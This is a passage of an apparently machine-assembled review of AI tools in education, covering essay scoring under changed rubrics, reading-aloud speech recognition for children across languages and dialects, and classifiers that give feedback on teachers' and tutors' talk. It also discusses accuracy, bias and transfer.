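Both adaptation methods learn about a new assignment from its essays. If a teacher keeps the assignment and changes the rubric, the essays look the same. A discriminator would find no difference, and 64 unscored essays would not show that the right scores had changed. This is concept drift, since only P(y | x) has changed. The scorer has to learn the new standard from the rubric's wording or from essays that people have scored with the new rubric.

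*When Rubrics Change*, the main test of this problem, uses ratings from *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025). Seven graduate students divided 500 PERSUADE essays among themselves and rated each essay on six rubrics, two for each of three skills. The levels on every rubric are 0 (not applicable), 1 (below emerging), 2 (emerging), 3 (expanding) and 4 (exemplifying).

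| Skill | Rubric | Most common level | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information analysis | Synthesizing multiple sources | Not applicable (57%) | 0.6 |
| Information analysis | Evaluating evidence strength | Emerging (73%) | 1.7 |
| Argument generation | Using counterarguments | Not applicable (46%) | 1.1 |
| Argument generation | Using facts and opinions | Expanding (34%) | 1.9 |
| Logical reasoning | Drawing conclusions | Emerging (60%) | 2.2 |
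| Logical reasoning | Using logical fallacies | Expanding (46%) | 2.2 |

The raters rated 299 essays "emerging" for drawing conclusions and 287 "not applicable" for synthesizing sources, so at least 86 essays received both ratings. These essays reach a specific conclusion without citing any source, and both ratings are correct.

Peczuh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these ratings and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On new essays with familiar rubrics, alpha was 0.606. It fell only to 0.599 when they removed the descriptions of the levels and left each rubric's name and definition. A model that always scores with the same six rubrics can learn the usual ratings for each one, so the written criteria add little. On unfamiliar rubrics, alpha was 0.422 with the descriptions and near zero without them.

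A scorer therefore might not use the rubric it is given, and teachers who tried AI grading in Washington State complained about this.

### New rubrics, with and without new essays

Peczuh and colleagues' model had already trained on the test essays with other rubrics, so only the rubric was new. *When Rubrics Change* separates the two changes. The researchers set aside a fifth of the essays for testing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the four rubrics for two skills, tested it on the two rubrics for the third, and repeated this for each skill.

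The harder condition tested the model on a new rubric and new essays. In the easier one, only the rubric was new, because the model had trained on the test essays with human ratings for the other four rubrics. An intermediate condition replaced those human ratings with the model's own predictions.

One of the study's two remedies is to give the model extra ratings, as in the easier condition. For example, a school that has already rated its essays for evidence can use those ratings when it adds a rubric for counterarguments. They show the model how people judged the same essays on a different criterion.

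The other remedy adds a step between essay and score. The researchers defined six traits that any argument might have:

- a clear claim
- coherent structure
- supporting evidence
- an explanation of how the evidence supports the claim
- attention to other viewpoints
- depth of analysis

GPT-4.1 rated each trait of every essay on a three-level scale. Llama then learned to predict these ratings along with the score, so that it could apply what it had learned about arguments to a new rubric.

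The main measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a level combines what fraction of the essays the model placed at that level belonged there and what fraction of the essays that belonged there the model identified.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 37.2% | 0.222 | 0.251 |
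| Llama, new rubric and new essays | 39.9% | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| The same, also predicting traits | 43.6% | 0.403 | 0.363 |
| Llama, new rubric alone | 47.0% | 0.431 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5 mini, no fine-tuning | 49.2% | 0.410 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5, no fine-tuning | 53.2% | 0.450 | 0.476 |

With new rubrics and new essays, predicting traits raised F1 by 0.050. Human ratings of the test essays on other rubrics raised it by 0.078, and adding traits to those ratings gave no consistent further gain. The model's own guesses raised F1 by 0.023, which was not statistically significant. Asking the model to write a comment on each trait lowered F1 to 0.329.

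One essay shows how traits can help. It cited no sources, so the human rating for source synthesis was "not applicable". The model without traits rated it "expanding", counting a mention of the Mona Lisa as a source. The model with traits described the evidence as limited and the analysis as descriptive, and gave the correct rating. The researchers chose this example because traits had helped.

The traits may have succeeded partly because the researchers designed them to capture qualities that recur across these six rubrics. For example, the trait "attention to other viewpoints" is close to the rubric on counterarguments. A rubric for humour or narrative voice would have no similar match among the traits. Nobody has checked GPT-4.1's trait ratings against human ones.

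The researchers pooled all six rubrics before calculating accuracy, macro F1 and alpha, so a model gets credit for matching the pattern that most essays score low on synthesizing sources and higher on drawing conclusions. On the full set of 500 essays, a rule that ignores the essay and always gives the most common level for the rubric would have an accuracy of 53%, a macro F1 of 0.36 and an alpha of about 0.47 (treating the levels as evenly spaced). It would match GPT-5 on two of the three measures and slightly exceed the F1 of the fine-tuned Llama without traits.

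No model in the test had the usual score levels for the new rubrics, so the rule is not a fair comparison. But its result means the gains could come partly from better guesses about how essays generally score on a rubric, and only partly from telling better essays from worse ones. The results for familiar rubrics show how much pooling can matter, since Peczuh and colleagues' pooled alpha was 0.606 but the six separate alphas averaged only 0.44.

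A teacher could supply the missing information about usual levels by rating a few essays with the new rubric. Peczuh and colleagues likewise expect that new rubrics will require a small set of rated essays. Neither study tests a new rubric and a new assignment together, which a teacher who writes both would need. Because the essays were divided at random, the test essays probably came from the same assignments as the rest.

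### Does better transfer bring fairer scores?

In their 2024 comparison of nine methods, Yang and colleagues also tested whether students' characteristics explained any of the methods' errors. They found bias most often for economic status. They concluded that methods trained on the assignment being scored were generally more biased than those trained on other assignments. One neural network, SKIPFLOW-LSTM, accounts for much of that difference. The table shows the average number of assignments, out of 12, on which economic status was significantly related to a method's errors.

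| Methods | Size of error | Direction of error | Direction, given the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same assignment (5) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The same without SKIPFLOW-LSTM (4) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Trained on other assignments (4) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Without SKIPFLOW-LSTM, the methods trained on the same assignment look fairer on two measures and less fair on the third. The third is the closest to a group offset, but it can favour inaccurate scorers. It depends on the share of the variation in errors that economic status explains, which is roughly

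g(1 − g)d² / σ²

where g is the disadvantaged students' share of the class, d is their offset and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If half the students are disadvantaged and their offset is 0.2 points, the share is 2.8% when σ is 0.6 and only 1.2% when σ is 0.9. The less accurate scorer appears fairer although it treats the group no better.

The two SVMs make a cleaner comparison. Each had 36 checks for bias, using three measures on each of 12 assignments. The full version had two significant results and the reduced version had one, while chance would produce about two for each version. So the version that transferred to new assignments was about as fair as the other, and there was little sign of bias in either.

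Other evidence also suggests that transfer and fairness are separate matters. The TOEFL scorer stayed accurate on new assignments, but its scores were still offset by different amounts for different first languages. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that scorers for a French test did slightly better on a new collection of essays and showed no bias on it. However, the new collection had more raters, and more reliable human scores would by themselves raise the scorers' agreement with them.

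Neither adaptation method is designed to remove a bias that the human raters shared, so it can carry over to the new assignment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that merging does not guarantee fairness. They report no results by group, although the PERSUADE data would have allowed this.

Adding essay length to the scoring model, as Rangel and Davalos did, could directly change group averages. In the one formula they print, the score before rounding includes 1.39 times the natural logarithm of the word count. If the language models gave two essays the same score, a 504-word essay would therefore score about 0.3 points higher before rounding than a 400-word one. In PERSUADE, essays average roughly 504 words for Asian students and 400 for Black and Hispanic students. The adjustment might reduce an offset like the one GPT-4o showed against Asian American students. Whether that would be fairer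 depends on how much of the raters' preference for longer essays reflects better writing.

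## Reading-aloud software for children whose speech it was not trained on

Reading-aloud software has to recognize the words a child says before it can give feedback, whereas an essay scorer already has the words the student wrote. Recognition is harder when the child's voice, language or dialect is unlike those in the training data. When the software gets a word wrong, it can correct a child who made no mistake.

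### From sound to a reading score

Once the recogniser has produced a transcript, the program has to align it with the passage. *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reading screener for children in kindergarten to second grade does this. The screener finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts and counts those words as correct. It counts unmatched passage words as missing and unmatched transcript words as extra. If a missing word and an extra word are next to each other, it treats them as one misread word.

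Schools often measure reading in words correct per minute (WCPM), which combines accuracy and speed:

WCPM = (words in the passage − reading errors) × 60 / reading time in seconds

Suppose a child attempts 60 words in a minute, reads 55 correctly and misreads five. If the software catches all five misreadings but wrongly rejects 10% of the words she read correctly, it reports about 50 words instead of 55. It also marks ten or eleven words as wrong, and about half of those were right. In general,

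reported correct words = c(1 − f) + ma

where c is the number of words read correctly, m is the number misread, f is the share of correct words that the software rejects and a is the share of misread words that it accepts. The two kinds of error push the total in opposite directions. If the software rejected 10% of the correct words and accepted all five misreadings, it would report 54.5 words. That is almost the right score, even though the child had read every word it marked as wrong correctly.

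Studies of speech recognisers usually report a different measure, word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in an accurate transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser got wrong, left out and added. A low WER does not guarantee good feedback. Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a recogniser for Dutch children's reading and reached a WER of 10.9%, but its F1 score for detecting misreadings was only 0.49. Misreadings are usually much rarer than correct words, so false alarms can outnumber them even if only a modest share of correct words is flagged. In the example above, F1 would be about 0.65 even if the recogniser caught every misreading.

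Some recognisers also hide misreadings. *ASR In Literacy* (Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "sit" for "sat" when reading "the cat sat on the mat". A model such as OpenAI's Whisper writes "sat", because it learned from tidied transcripts and uses the surrounding words to interpret unclear sounds. Developers can even get better results by encouraging such corrections. One track of a recent competition in children's speech recognition rewarded models for transcribing the words a child meant to say (Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*).

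### A reading app for Bambara

An be kalan is an open-source app for children learning to read in Bambara, a language spoken in Mali. RobotsMali, a research laboratory in Bamako, built the app and tested it in the city's schools. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara* (Dembele, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the project, from the first recordings to use in the classroom.

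The developers started with two recognisers already trained on about 130 hours of Bambara speech. Soloni has about 114 million parameters and QuartzNet about 18 million. Both are small enough to run on a mid-priced phone without an internet connection, and Soloni processes eight seconds of reading in less than a second.

To adapt them to children, the team recorded 60 readers in the Bamako region, aged 9 to 18 but mostly between 13 and 17. The children read from 22 textbooks and produced 55 hours of recordings. The team kept about 47 hours after removing incomplete readings, duplicates and faulty records. Only 1.6 hours of this was unique reading material, and the rest was other children reading the same texts.

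After early trials, the team changed the recording app to show one phrase at a time, offer an optional audio prompt and let children replay a recording before accepting it. These changes, together with changes to how the software processed the recordings, raised the share of usable recordings from 71% to 92%.

Dembele and colleagues then fine-tuned each recogniser on either the 1.6 hours of unique material or all the recordings. They tested the fine-tuned models on 53 minutes of 11 other children reading from 11 other books.

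| Recogniser | Children's reading used for fine-tuning | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Soloni | None | 42% |
| Soloni | 1.6 hours | 23% |
| Soloni | 47.2 hours, including repeated texts | 22% |
| QuartzNet | 1.6 hours | 93% |
| QuartzNet | 47.2 hours, including repeated texts | 40% |

Almost all of Soloni's improvement came from the first 1.6 hours of recordings. Another 45 hours of different voices reading the same texts barely helped, so Dembele and colleagues conclude that new texts would help more than further readings of the old ones. The training results support this conclusion. In the runs without data augmentation, WER fell below 4% on the training recordings but levelled off at about 23% for Soloni on validation recordings, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the textbooks. Hiding random parts of each recording during training is a standard way to discourage memorisation,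 but it did not improve on the best result.

The remaining errors were concentrated among the youngest readers. For children under 10, fine-tuning lowered Soloni's WER from 56% to 29%, nearly the same proportional improvement as for all readers together. This estimate is rough because the test had only 93 utterances from this age group. If the 11 children read similar amounts, those utterances came from only one or two of them.

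Young children's speech is hard to recognise in better-resourced languages too, because their voices are higher, their pronunciation is less stable and their pace is more irregular. But a shortage of recordings may explain much of the gap among schoolchildren. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* (2026) reports results for an English model that followed a competition with more than 515 hours of children's speech. The model's word error rate was 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at ages 5 to 7 and 10% at ages 8 to 11. The comparison is loose because the age groups may have done different speaking tasks, but it supports RobotsMali's plan to record more young readers.

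A word error rate of 22% could still produce a lot of false feedback. If the errors fell evenly across the passage and the app required an exact match, a child who read 55 words correctly would get credit for about 43. But the character error rate was only 8%, which suggests that many of the wrong words differed from the right ones by a letter or two. An app that accepted near matches would reject fewer correct words, but it would also accept small misreadings. Dembele and colleagues do not report how often either happens.

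Evaluators watched children use the app in ten classroom trials and collected teachers' opinions. They judged it suitable for continued use in nine trials, but found minor faults that needed correcting in eight of those nine. Teachers and children particularly liked the feedback on individual words. These results are encouraging evidence that people will use the app, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because a teacher's approval doesn't show how many of the corrections were right. Every reader in the trials was at least 10 years old, so the children for whom the recogniser works worst did not take part.

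### isiXhosa letters and words

*An End-to-End Approach for Child Reading Assessment in the Xhosa Language* (Chevtchenko, Navas and colleagues, 2025) describes a South African project with an easier task than transcribing a whole passage. Its models only had to decide whether a child had correctly read a known letter or word. Henkel and colleagues recommend models built around a known target for this kind of task.

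The researchers used 14,971 recordings of children in grades 1 to 4 reading ten items in isiXhosa, including the letter "n", the consonant "hl" and the word "molo". Three fluent speakers marked each recording as correct or incorrect. The researchers kept the 12,747 recordings on which all three agreed and fine-tuned three speech models. The best versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 (a model that first learns from audio without transcripts) classified about 92% of test recordings correctly, and the best version of HuBERT classified 87%.

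The mix of training examples affected which mistakes the software made. The table compares two versions of wav2vec 2.0 with nearly identical overall accuracy.

| Training recordings per item | Accuracy | Misreadings accepted | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 correct, 200 incorrect | 91.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 200 correct, 300 incorrect | 91.7% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

A developer who adds more examples of mistakes may therefore get software that catches more mistakes but also corrects more children who read correctly.

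The last two columns probably understate the errors by about half. The study defines one as a share of the misread recordings and the other as a share of the correctly read ones. The test set had equal numbers of each, so an accuracy of 91.7% means the two rates should average 8.3%. The printed figures fit much better as shares of all recordings. If so, the first version rejected about 7% of correct readings and the second about 11%.

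The test was also easier than the Bambara one. The researchers split the recordings at random between training and testing, so the models were tested on the same ten items they had trained on, and possibly on the same children. The researchers also excluded the 15% of recordings on which the human markers disagreed, but a classroom app would have to judge such recordings too.

### English in Ghana

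Some recognisers may not need local recordings. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa*, tested Whisper V2 and wav2vec 2.0 on students in Ghana without fine-tuning either model. The students were 13 to 18 years old, most spoke English as a second or third language, and they read short English passages in their classrooms. On 60 recordings, the word error rate was 13.5% for Whisper and 25.2% for wav2vec 2.0.

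The researchers then used Whisper's transcripts to calculate reading speed. The automated scores averaged 110 words correct per minute, human raters' scores averaged 113, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.96. The two scores for an individual student differed by an average of five words per minute.

That is good enough for many uses, such as tracking a school's average. But Whisper also removed some repetitions and reading errors. For example, it wrote "he looked" where wav2vec 2.0 had "he locked he looked". Removing errors raises a student's score, while mishearing words lowers it, so some of the close agreement may come from errors that cancel out. That agreement would not help a student who wanted to know which words to practise.

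Wav2vec 2.0 preserved more of the students' errors but was less accurate with their accent. For example, it transcribed "rushing water" as "russian water" and "rock" as "rog". Feedback on individual words needs a recogniser that preserves misreadings and correctly transcribes accented words, and neither model did both. Chevtchenko and colleagues make a similar objection to using untuned models for their own task.

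The Ghana results also come from fairly fluent teenagers reading passages meant for much younger children, and the researchers selected recordings partly for their audio quality. On an American collection of children aged about 8 to 12 retelling stories, Whisper's WER was 10.2%, only 3.3 points lower than on the Ghanaian recordings. The two groups differed in age and task, so this gap does not isolate the effect of accent.

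### African American English: pronunciation and grammar

In Bamako, the main problem was that the recogniser's training data included too few children like those using it. With African American English, the sounds that should count as a correct reading can also differ. Dialect affects an essay scorer mainly through wording and spelling, but when a child reads aloud, the words are fixed and the difference is often in pronunciation.

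*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) separates the effects of a pronunciation feature, consonant cluster reduction, from those of a grammatical feature, the null copula. In consonant cluster reduction, a speaker simplifies the end of a word, so "test" sounds like "tes'". In the null copula, a speaker leaves out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". The researchers tested five openly available speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. The utterances came from interviews, so the study does not measure how well reading software works for children.

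Leaving out the copula was associated with a WER 10 to 14 points higher in utterances without consonant clusters. Cluster reduction changed the WER of a whole utterance by at most about three points, and only one recogniser showed an effect in all three analyses. But for every recogniser, the odds of transcribing the word with the cluster exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full cluster. When the two features occurred together, their effects roughly added up.

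Reading software gives feedback on individual words, so the pronunciation feature matters more there than its small effect on WER suggests. If a recogniser correctly transcribes 90% of words with a full final cluster, the study's odds ratios imply that it would correctly transcribe 81% to 88% of the same words with a reduced cluster. A child might read "test" correctly in her own dialect, but if the recogniser writes "tes" or "Tess", the alignment finds no match and the program marks a misreading.

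A recogniser that transcribed pronunciation more faithfully would not solve this. Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often seemed to write reduced words as speakers had said them. Their reference transcripts used standard spelling, so "tes" for "test" counted as an error, as it would in a program that compares the transcript with a printed passage. They did not count how often this happened. The effect of pronunciation is also uncertain because software classified which clusters were reduced, and its labels often differed from those of human annotators, who often disagreed with each other. Random misclassification would usually make the effect look smaller than it is.

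The grammatical feature has a different effect when a child is reading from a printed passage. If she reads "She is happy" as "She happy", she has left out a printed word, and an accurate program would report it missing. Whether to correct her is a teaching decision. A recogniser biased towards standard English might instead insert "is" and mark the word as read. In the interviews, that insertion counted as an error, and one insertion in an eight-word utterance would add 12.5 points to its WER. Insertions cannot be the whole explanation, since recognisers also did worse on other words in these utterances, but the 10 to 14 points are a poor guide to how often reading software would wrongly correct a child.

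### Accepting more than one pronunciation

One remedy is to list dialect pronunciations as correct. Mojarad and Tang did this in the dictionary they used to align words with recordings, where "accent" could end with or without its final "t". KIRA has a similar list for its test of single words, but only five of the 170 words have more than one accepted pronunciation, and those are common function words with a reduced form, such as "a". In the other 165, a dropped final consonant would count as a missing sound.

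Fine-tuning KIRA's recognisers on children's speech reduced WER from 13.88% to 8.84% and the error rate for individual speech sounds from 41.66% to 23.00%. But the developers generated the sound labels for this training from written transcripts, using software that converts words to their expected pronunciations. If a child said "tes'" and the transcript had "test", the label would normally include a final "t" that the child never pronounced. Training on such labels could make the recogniser output standard pronunciations that children didn't use. This might protect some dialect speakers from false corrections, but it would also hide real misreadings.

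Accepting more pronunciations has a similar drawback. When a child reduces the final consonant cluster in "guessed", it sounds like "guess". If the program accepts this pronunciation, it cannot detect when a child has overlooked the "-ed". The same sound can be a correct reading from one child and a mistake from another, so the program needs information about how each child usually speaks. A teacher who talks with the child every day has this information. The software would have to get it from other recordings of the child or from the teacher.

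Larger models may not solve the problem either. Mojarad and Tang compared models within two families and found that the larger or better-trained version made fewer errors overall, but neither feature's effect consistently shrank.

### Evidence on children and commercial products

Most research on dialect and speech recognition concerns general speech rather than children reading. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2020 test of five commercial recognisers in which the word error rate was about twice as high for speakers of African American English. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) examines eleven pronunciation features in commercial systems, which are also general-purpose. In *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*, the Learning Agency calls for more systematic research on how dialect affects the recognition of children's speech.

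One study of children found that speech recognition was only slightly less accurate for speakers of African American English. In *An Equitable Framework for Automatically Assessing Children's Oral Narrative Language Abilities*, Johnson, Veeramani and colleagues (2023) used existing recordings of 184 students in grades 3 to 8 around Atlanta retelling a story. Whisper's word error rate was 26.8% for speakers of African American English and 25.4% for the others, many of whom had Southern features in their speech that might also cause errors.

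The automated scores differed more between the groups. A simple program that searched Whisper's transcripts for keywords put 84.4% of African American English speakers in the right score band, compared with 89.7% of the others. With human transcripts, the figures were nearly equal (87.9% and 88.2%), which suggests recognition errors caused the gap. But the groups had only 116 and 68 students, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. A more accurate scoring model also had a gap of about five points, but it was just as large with human transcripts, so better speech recognition would not have removed it. The students were also retelling a story, which is a different task from reading one aloud.

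Companies have published less that outsiders can check. Curriculum Associates, an education company, acknowledges that a system trained mainly on adults speaking standard English may make more errors recognizing the speech of children who speak African American English. Dong and colleagues complain that makers of commercial reading systems do not disclose their recognition methods or benchmark results.

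Amira Learning makes software that listens to children read and calls it the most widely used reading screener and tutor in the United States. In *Delivering Equity* (2026), the company says that the software checks for reading errors in a known text instead of transcribing open-ended speech. The company trained it on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech and told annotators not to mark accent or dialect as misreading. That instruction addresses a real weakness in speech labeling. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers, identifies annotators unfamiliar with African American English as one source of bias.

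In a Texas study that Amira Learning cites, the software agreed with human scorers on 96.9% of more than 301,000 words. If that figure is right, the software wrongly rejected at most about 3% of words, well below the 10% in the example above. For children whose native language was not English, agreement was 95.8%, so disagreements were about a third more common than in the full sample. The company reports similar agreement for Black and white students in kindergarten to second grade.

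The company's other evidence is weaker. The company emphasises that scores are equally reliable across groups, but a test can reliably score a group too low. It also reports that few test items are unusually hard for Black or Hispanic students compared with white students of the same overall ability. If the software marked dialect speakers down on every item, their measured ability would fall too, and this comparison could miss the problem.

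The agreement figures for Black students also do not establish how well the software handles dialect, since not all Black students speak African American English and those who do use its features to different degrees. In a better test, listeners familiar with the dialect would mark recordings of children reading, and researchers would report separately how often the software rejected correct words and how often it accepted misreadings. Amira Learning may already have much of the material, since African American students make up 25% of the data its experts annotated by hand.

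## Automated feedback on how teachers and tutors talk

Software that gives teachers feedback on their talk must recognise remarks that vary with the subject, the size of the group and local custom. It has no script to check those remarks against, whereas software that listens to a child read can compare the child's words with the printed passage.

### From a recording to a count

Classifiers of teachers' talk often look for "talk moves", remarks meant to get students to explain their thinking or respond to each other. *The TalkMoves Dataset* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes an application that reports these moves to maths teachers. The teacher uploads a recording, and the software transcribes it and splits the transcript into sentences. It marks each sentence as the teacher's or a student's and labels it as one of six teacher moves, one of four student moves, or "none". The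 teacher then sees how often each move occurred and figures such as the teacher's share of the talk.

The developers built the application with part of the TalkMoves dataset, which contains 567 transcripts of maths lessons from kindergarten to grade 12, produced and labelled by hand. Some moves depend on what came before. For example, "Add two here" is a restatement if a student has just said it, and an instruction otherwise. The classifier in *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (2021) therefore processes each teacher sentence together with the student sentence before it.

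As with the scorers tested on new rubrics, researchers usually measure success by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a teacher presses for reasoning 20 times, and the classifier flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are right, is 0.60. Recall, the share of real presses that the classifier flags, is 0.75. F1 is therefore 0.67.

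*EduBehaviors* (Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of classifier on lessons from this collection. In the more accurate one, Claude Opus 5 answered 103 true-or-false questions about each sentence, such as whether it poses a new exercise. A simple statistical model then assigned a label based on the answers and on which of 100 common words the sentence contained. In the cheaper one, small models trained on large models' answers answered the questions instead.

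| Move | Example | Share of teacher sentences | F1, Claude Opus 5 | F1, small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for accuracy | "Can you give an example of an ordered pair?" | 13.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Keeping everyone together | "What did Eliza just say her equation was?" | 13.1% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Revoicing (rewording a student's idea) | "Julia told us she would add two here." | 2.3% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
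| Getting students to relate | "Do you agree with Juan that the answer is 7/10?" | 1.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Restating | "Add two here." | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Pressing for reasoning | "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" | 1.2% | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The small models did so badly on restating and revoicing because they received each sentence without the ones before it. They were nearly as good as Opus 5 at finding presses for reasoning, which a listener can often recognise from the question alone.

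The Opus 5 version reached an F1 of 0.76, averaged over the six moves and "none". *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025) reported at most 0.61 from giving a language model the coding manual and some examples. Its best model was the older Claude Opus 4.5, and that model had no labelled lessons to train on, so the true-or-false statements are not the only reason for the gap.

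### What a count leaves out

Even a perfect count of a move treats every example alike. In *CantoTalk*, Sharma, Liu and Yeung studied 64 maths lessons in Hong Kong primary schools and found that experienced and novice teachers both asked many quick questions. The experienced teachers more often used them to bring out a mathematical relationship, such as what follows when two fractions have the same denominator, while novices more often checked that students were following the procedure. The researchers found this difference by reading examples, and a tally of questions could not have revealed it. Years of experience are, however, only a rough guide to skill.

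Hong Kong teachers also often ask the whole class to answer in unison. TalkMoves has no label for this, unlike Sharma and colleagues' scheme, so a classifier trained on TalkMoves would have to give it another label. Sharma and colleagues cite research in Shanghai, Seoul and Melbourne classrooms which found that choral answers and deliberate silence can develop mathematical competence as well as individual talk does. A dashboard that rewards individual talk would rate such a lesson poorly.

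Expectations about who should speak also differ within a country. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) describes an eighth-grade maths class on the US West Coast where activities typically began with a few minutes at "voice level zero". One boy, Carlos, worked diligently on his own but rarely spoke, so he would look disengaged in a transcript.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 label recordings of group work, then showed four students the labels on their own talk. The students accepted most of them. But when Ximena said "Math pisses me off" halfway through a problem, the model labelled it off-task, and she objected that she had been talking about maths. When Diego said he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", the model labelled it as a claim and a disagreement. He said it was a guess, and asked why there was no label for guessing. A more accurate classifier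 would not have satisfied him, because it would still have lacked that label.

In TalkMoves, 67% of the teachers' sentences get no label. Naim, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Actionable Pedagogical Feedback*, argue that such unlabeled sentences guide and structure the discussion. They also point out that one sentence can serve several purposes, but a single label records only one.

### A trial with 1,030 volunteer tutors

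*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such feedback changes how people teach. The trial ran on Schoolhouse.world, a free platform where volunteers, mostly high-school students, tutor small groups online. It covered two four-week courses in spring 2024 for the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, with 7,443 learners and 6,508 recorded sessions.

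A third of the tutors received no feedback. Another third received feedback on their own talk after most sessions. The remaining tutors received the same feedback, and their learners also saw the learners' and tutor's shares of the talk.

The tutors' feedback began with their share of the talk and the proportion of learners who took part, followed by up to three moments from their own transcript that illustrated a particular move. About every other session, they also got suggestions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the transcript.

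The researchers took their classifiers from earlier work. To identify eliciting (inviting learners' ideas), they used one model that detected questions and another, trained on TalkMoves, that detected when tutors pressed for reasoning or accuracy. A separate model measured uptake, the extent to which a tutor builds on what a learner has said. The classifier for learners' reasoning came from *The NCTE Transcripts* (Demszky and Hill, 2022), which presents transcripts of 1,660 maths lessons that 317 American teachers gave to fourth- and fifth-graders between 2010 and 2013.

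| Measure | Tutors without feedback | Change with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting, per hour | 17.2 | +1.4 (8%)* |
| Uptake, per hour | 5.9 | +0.5 (9%)* |
| Learner reasoning, per hour | 1.6 | +0.24 (15%)* |
| Learners who spoke at all | 80.1% | +2.4 points |
| Tutor's share of speaking time | 91.5% | −0.1 points |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The 15% increase amounts to only about one more remark with reasoning in every three or four 75-minute sessions. Practice-test scores, attendance and learners' ratings did not change significantly. However, roughly a third of the planned feedback never arrived, and some tutors in the comparison group had received feedback in an earlier course. Both problems would make the measured effects smaller than the true effects.

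The balance of talk did not change. The margin of error was less than one percentage point, so the trial was large enough to detect even a modest shift. Showing learners their share of the talk also made no difference.

An earlier trial of a similar system, M-Powering Teachers, had a different result. According to Demszky and colleagues, mentors who received its feedback in one-to-one online sessions took up 10% more of their students' ideas and talked 5% less. When a tutor stops talking, a student alone with them has an obvious opening to speak, but students in a group can each wait for someone else. Ten of the 17 peer tutors the researchers interviewed found the participation figures hard to act on, and eight of them blamed learners who would not join in.

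Some of those learners were typing. They wrote 85% of the words in the chat, but typed messages are short, and the chat made up less than 1% of all words. One learner complained that the feedback had reported "1% engagement" when her group had been answering in the chat.

### Transfer differs by label

Demszky and colleagues state that a classifier's accuracy depends on how closely a setting resembles its training data. Their own setting differed from that data because the tutors were teenagers rather than teachers, an average of about four learners attended, and software produced the transcripts, which introduced recognition errors. They checked the eliciting and uptake models on transcripts from the platform, but not the learner-reasoning model. The trial's largest percentage effect was therefore measured with the classifier that had the least evidence of accuracy. That model was trained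 on data from ten-year-olds and applied to teenagers preparing for the SAT.

Data from a different setting can still help. Cao, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Talk Moves Analysis in Mathematics Tutoring through Classroom Teaching Discourse*, use classroom lessons to improve the analysis of tutoring. But the overall similarity between two settings isn't enough to predict how well a classifier will transfer, because the same classifier can transfer well for one label and fail for another.

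In *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this with written comments on educational YouTube videos. They trained a classifier on 20,000 comments from science channels and tested it on channels about four other subjects. The categories were Share (a simple opinion, fact or question), Explore (disagreement or doubt), Integrate (combining or comparing ideas) and comments unrelated to learning. The table shows F1 scores.

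| Category | Science (training subject) | Medicine | Programming | Music | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to learning | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Share | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Explore | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Integrate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The classifier's performance on Share comments barely changed in medicine but fell sharply in language learning, where it labeled 35% of them as unrelated to learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that language learners share in ways not found in the science comments, such as writing a practice sentence. Human coders agreed closely in all four subjects, so the definitions could be applied across subjects. However, the coders knew each video's subject, while the classifier was given only the comment.

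The way the researchers built the test exaggerates the contrast between categories. Explore and Integrate comments were rare, so they used the classifier's predictions to find more candidates for the coders. Those that the classifier had missed were less likely to enter the test, which inflates its results on these two categories. Share comments that it had mistaken for Explore or Integrate did enter, and they counted as errors. This selection method cannot explain why the classifier labeled the practice sentences as irrelevant chatter. The classifier also did worse in language and music on random samples, where its average F1 was about 0.71 in each subject, compared with 0.86 in medicine.

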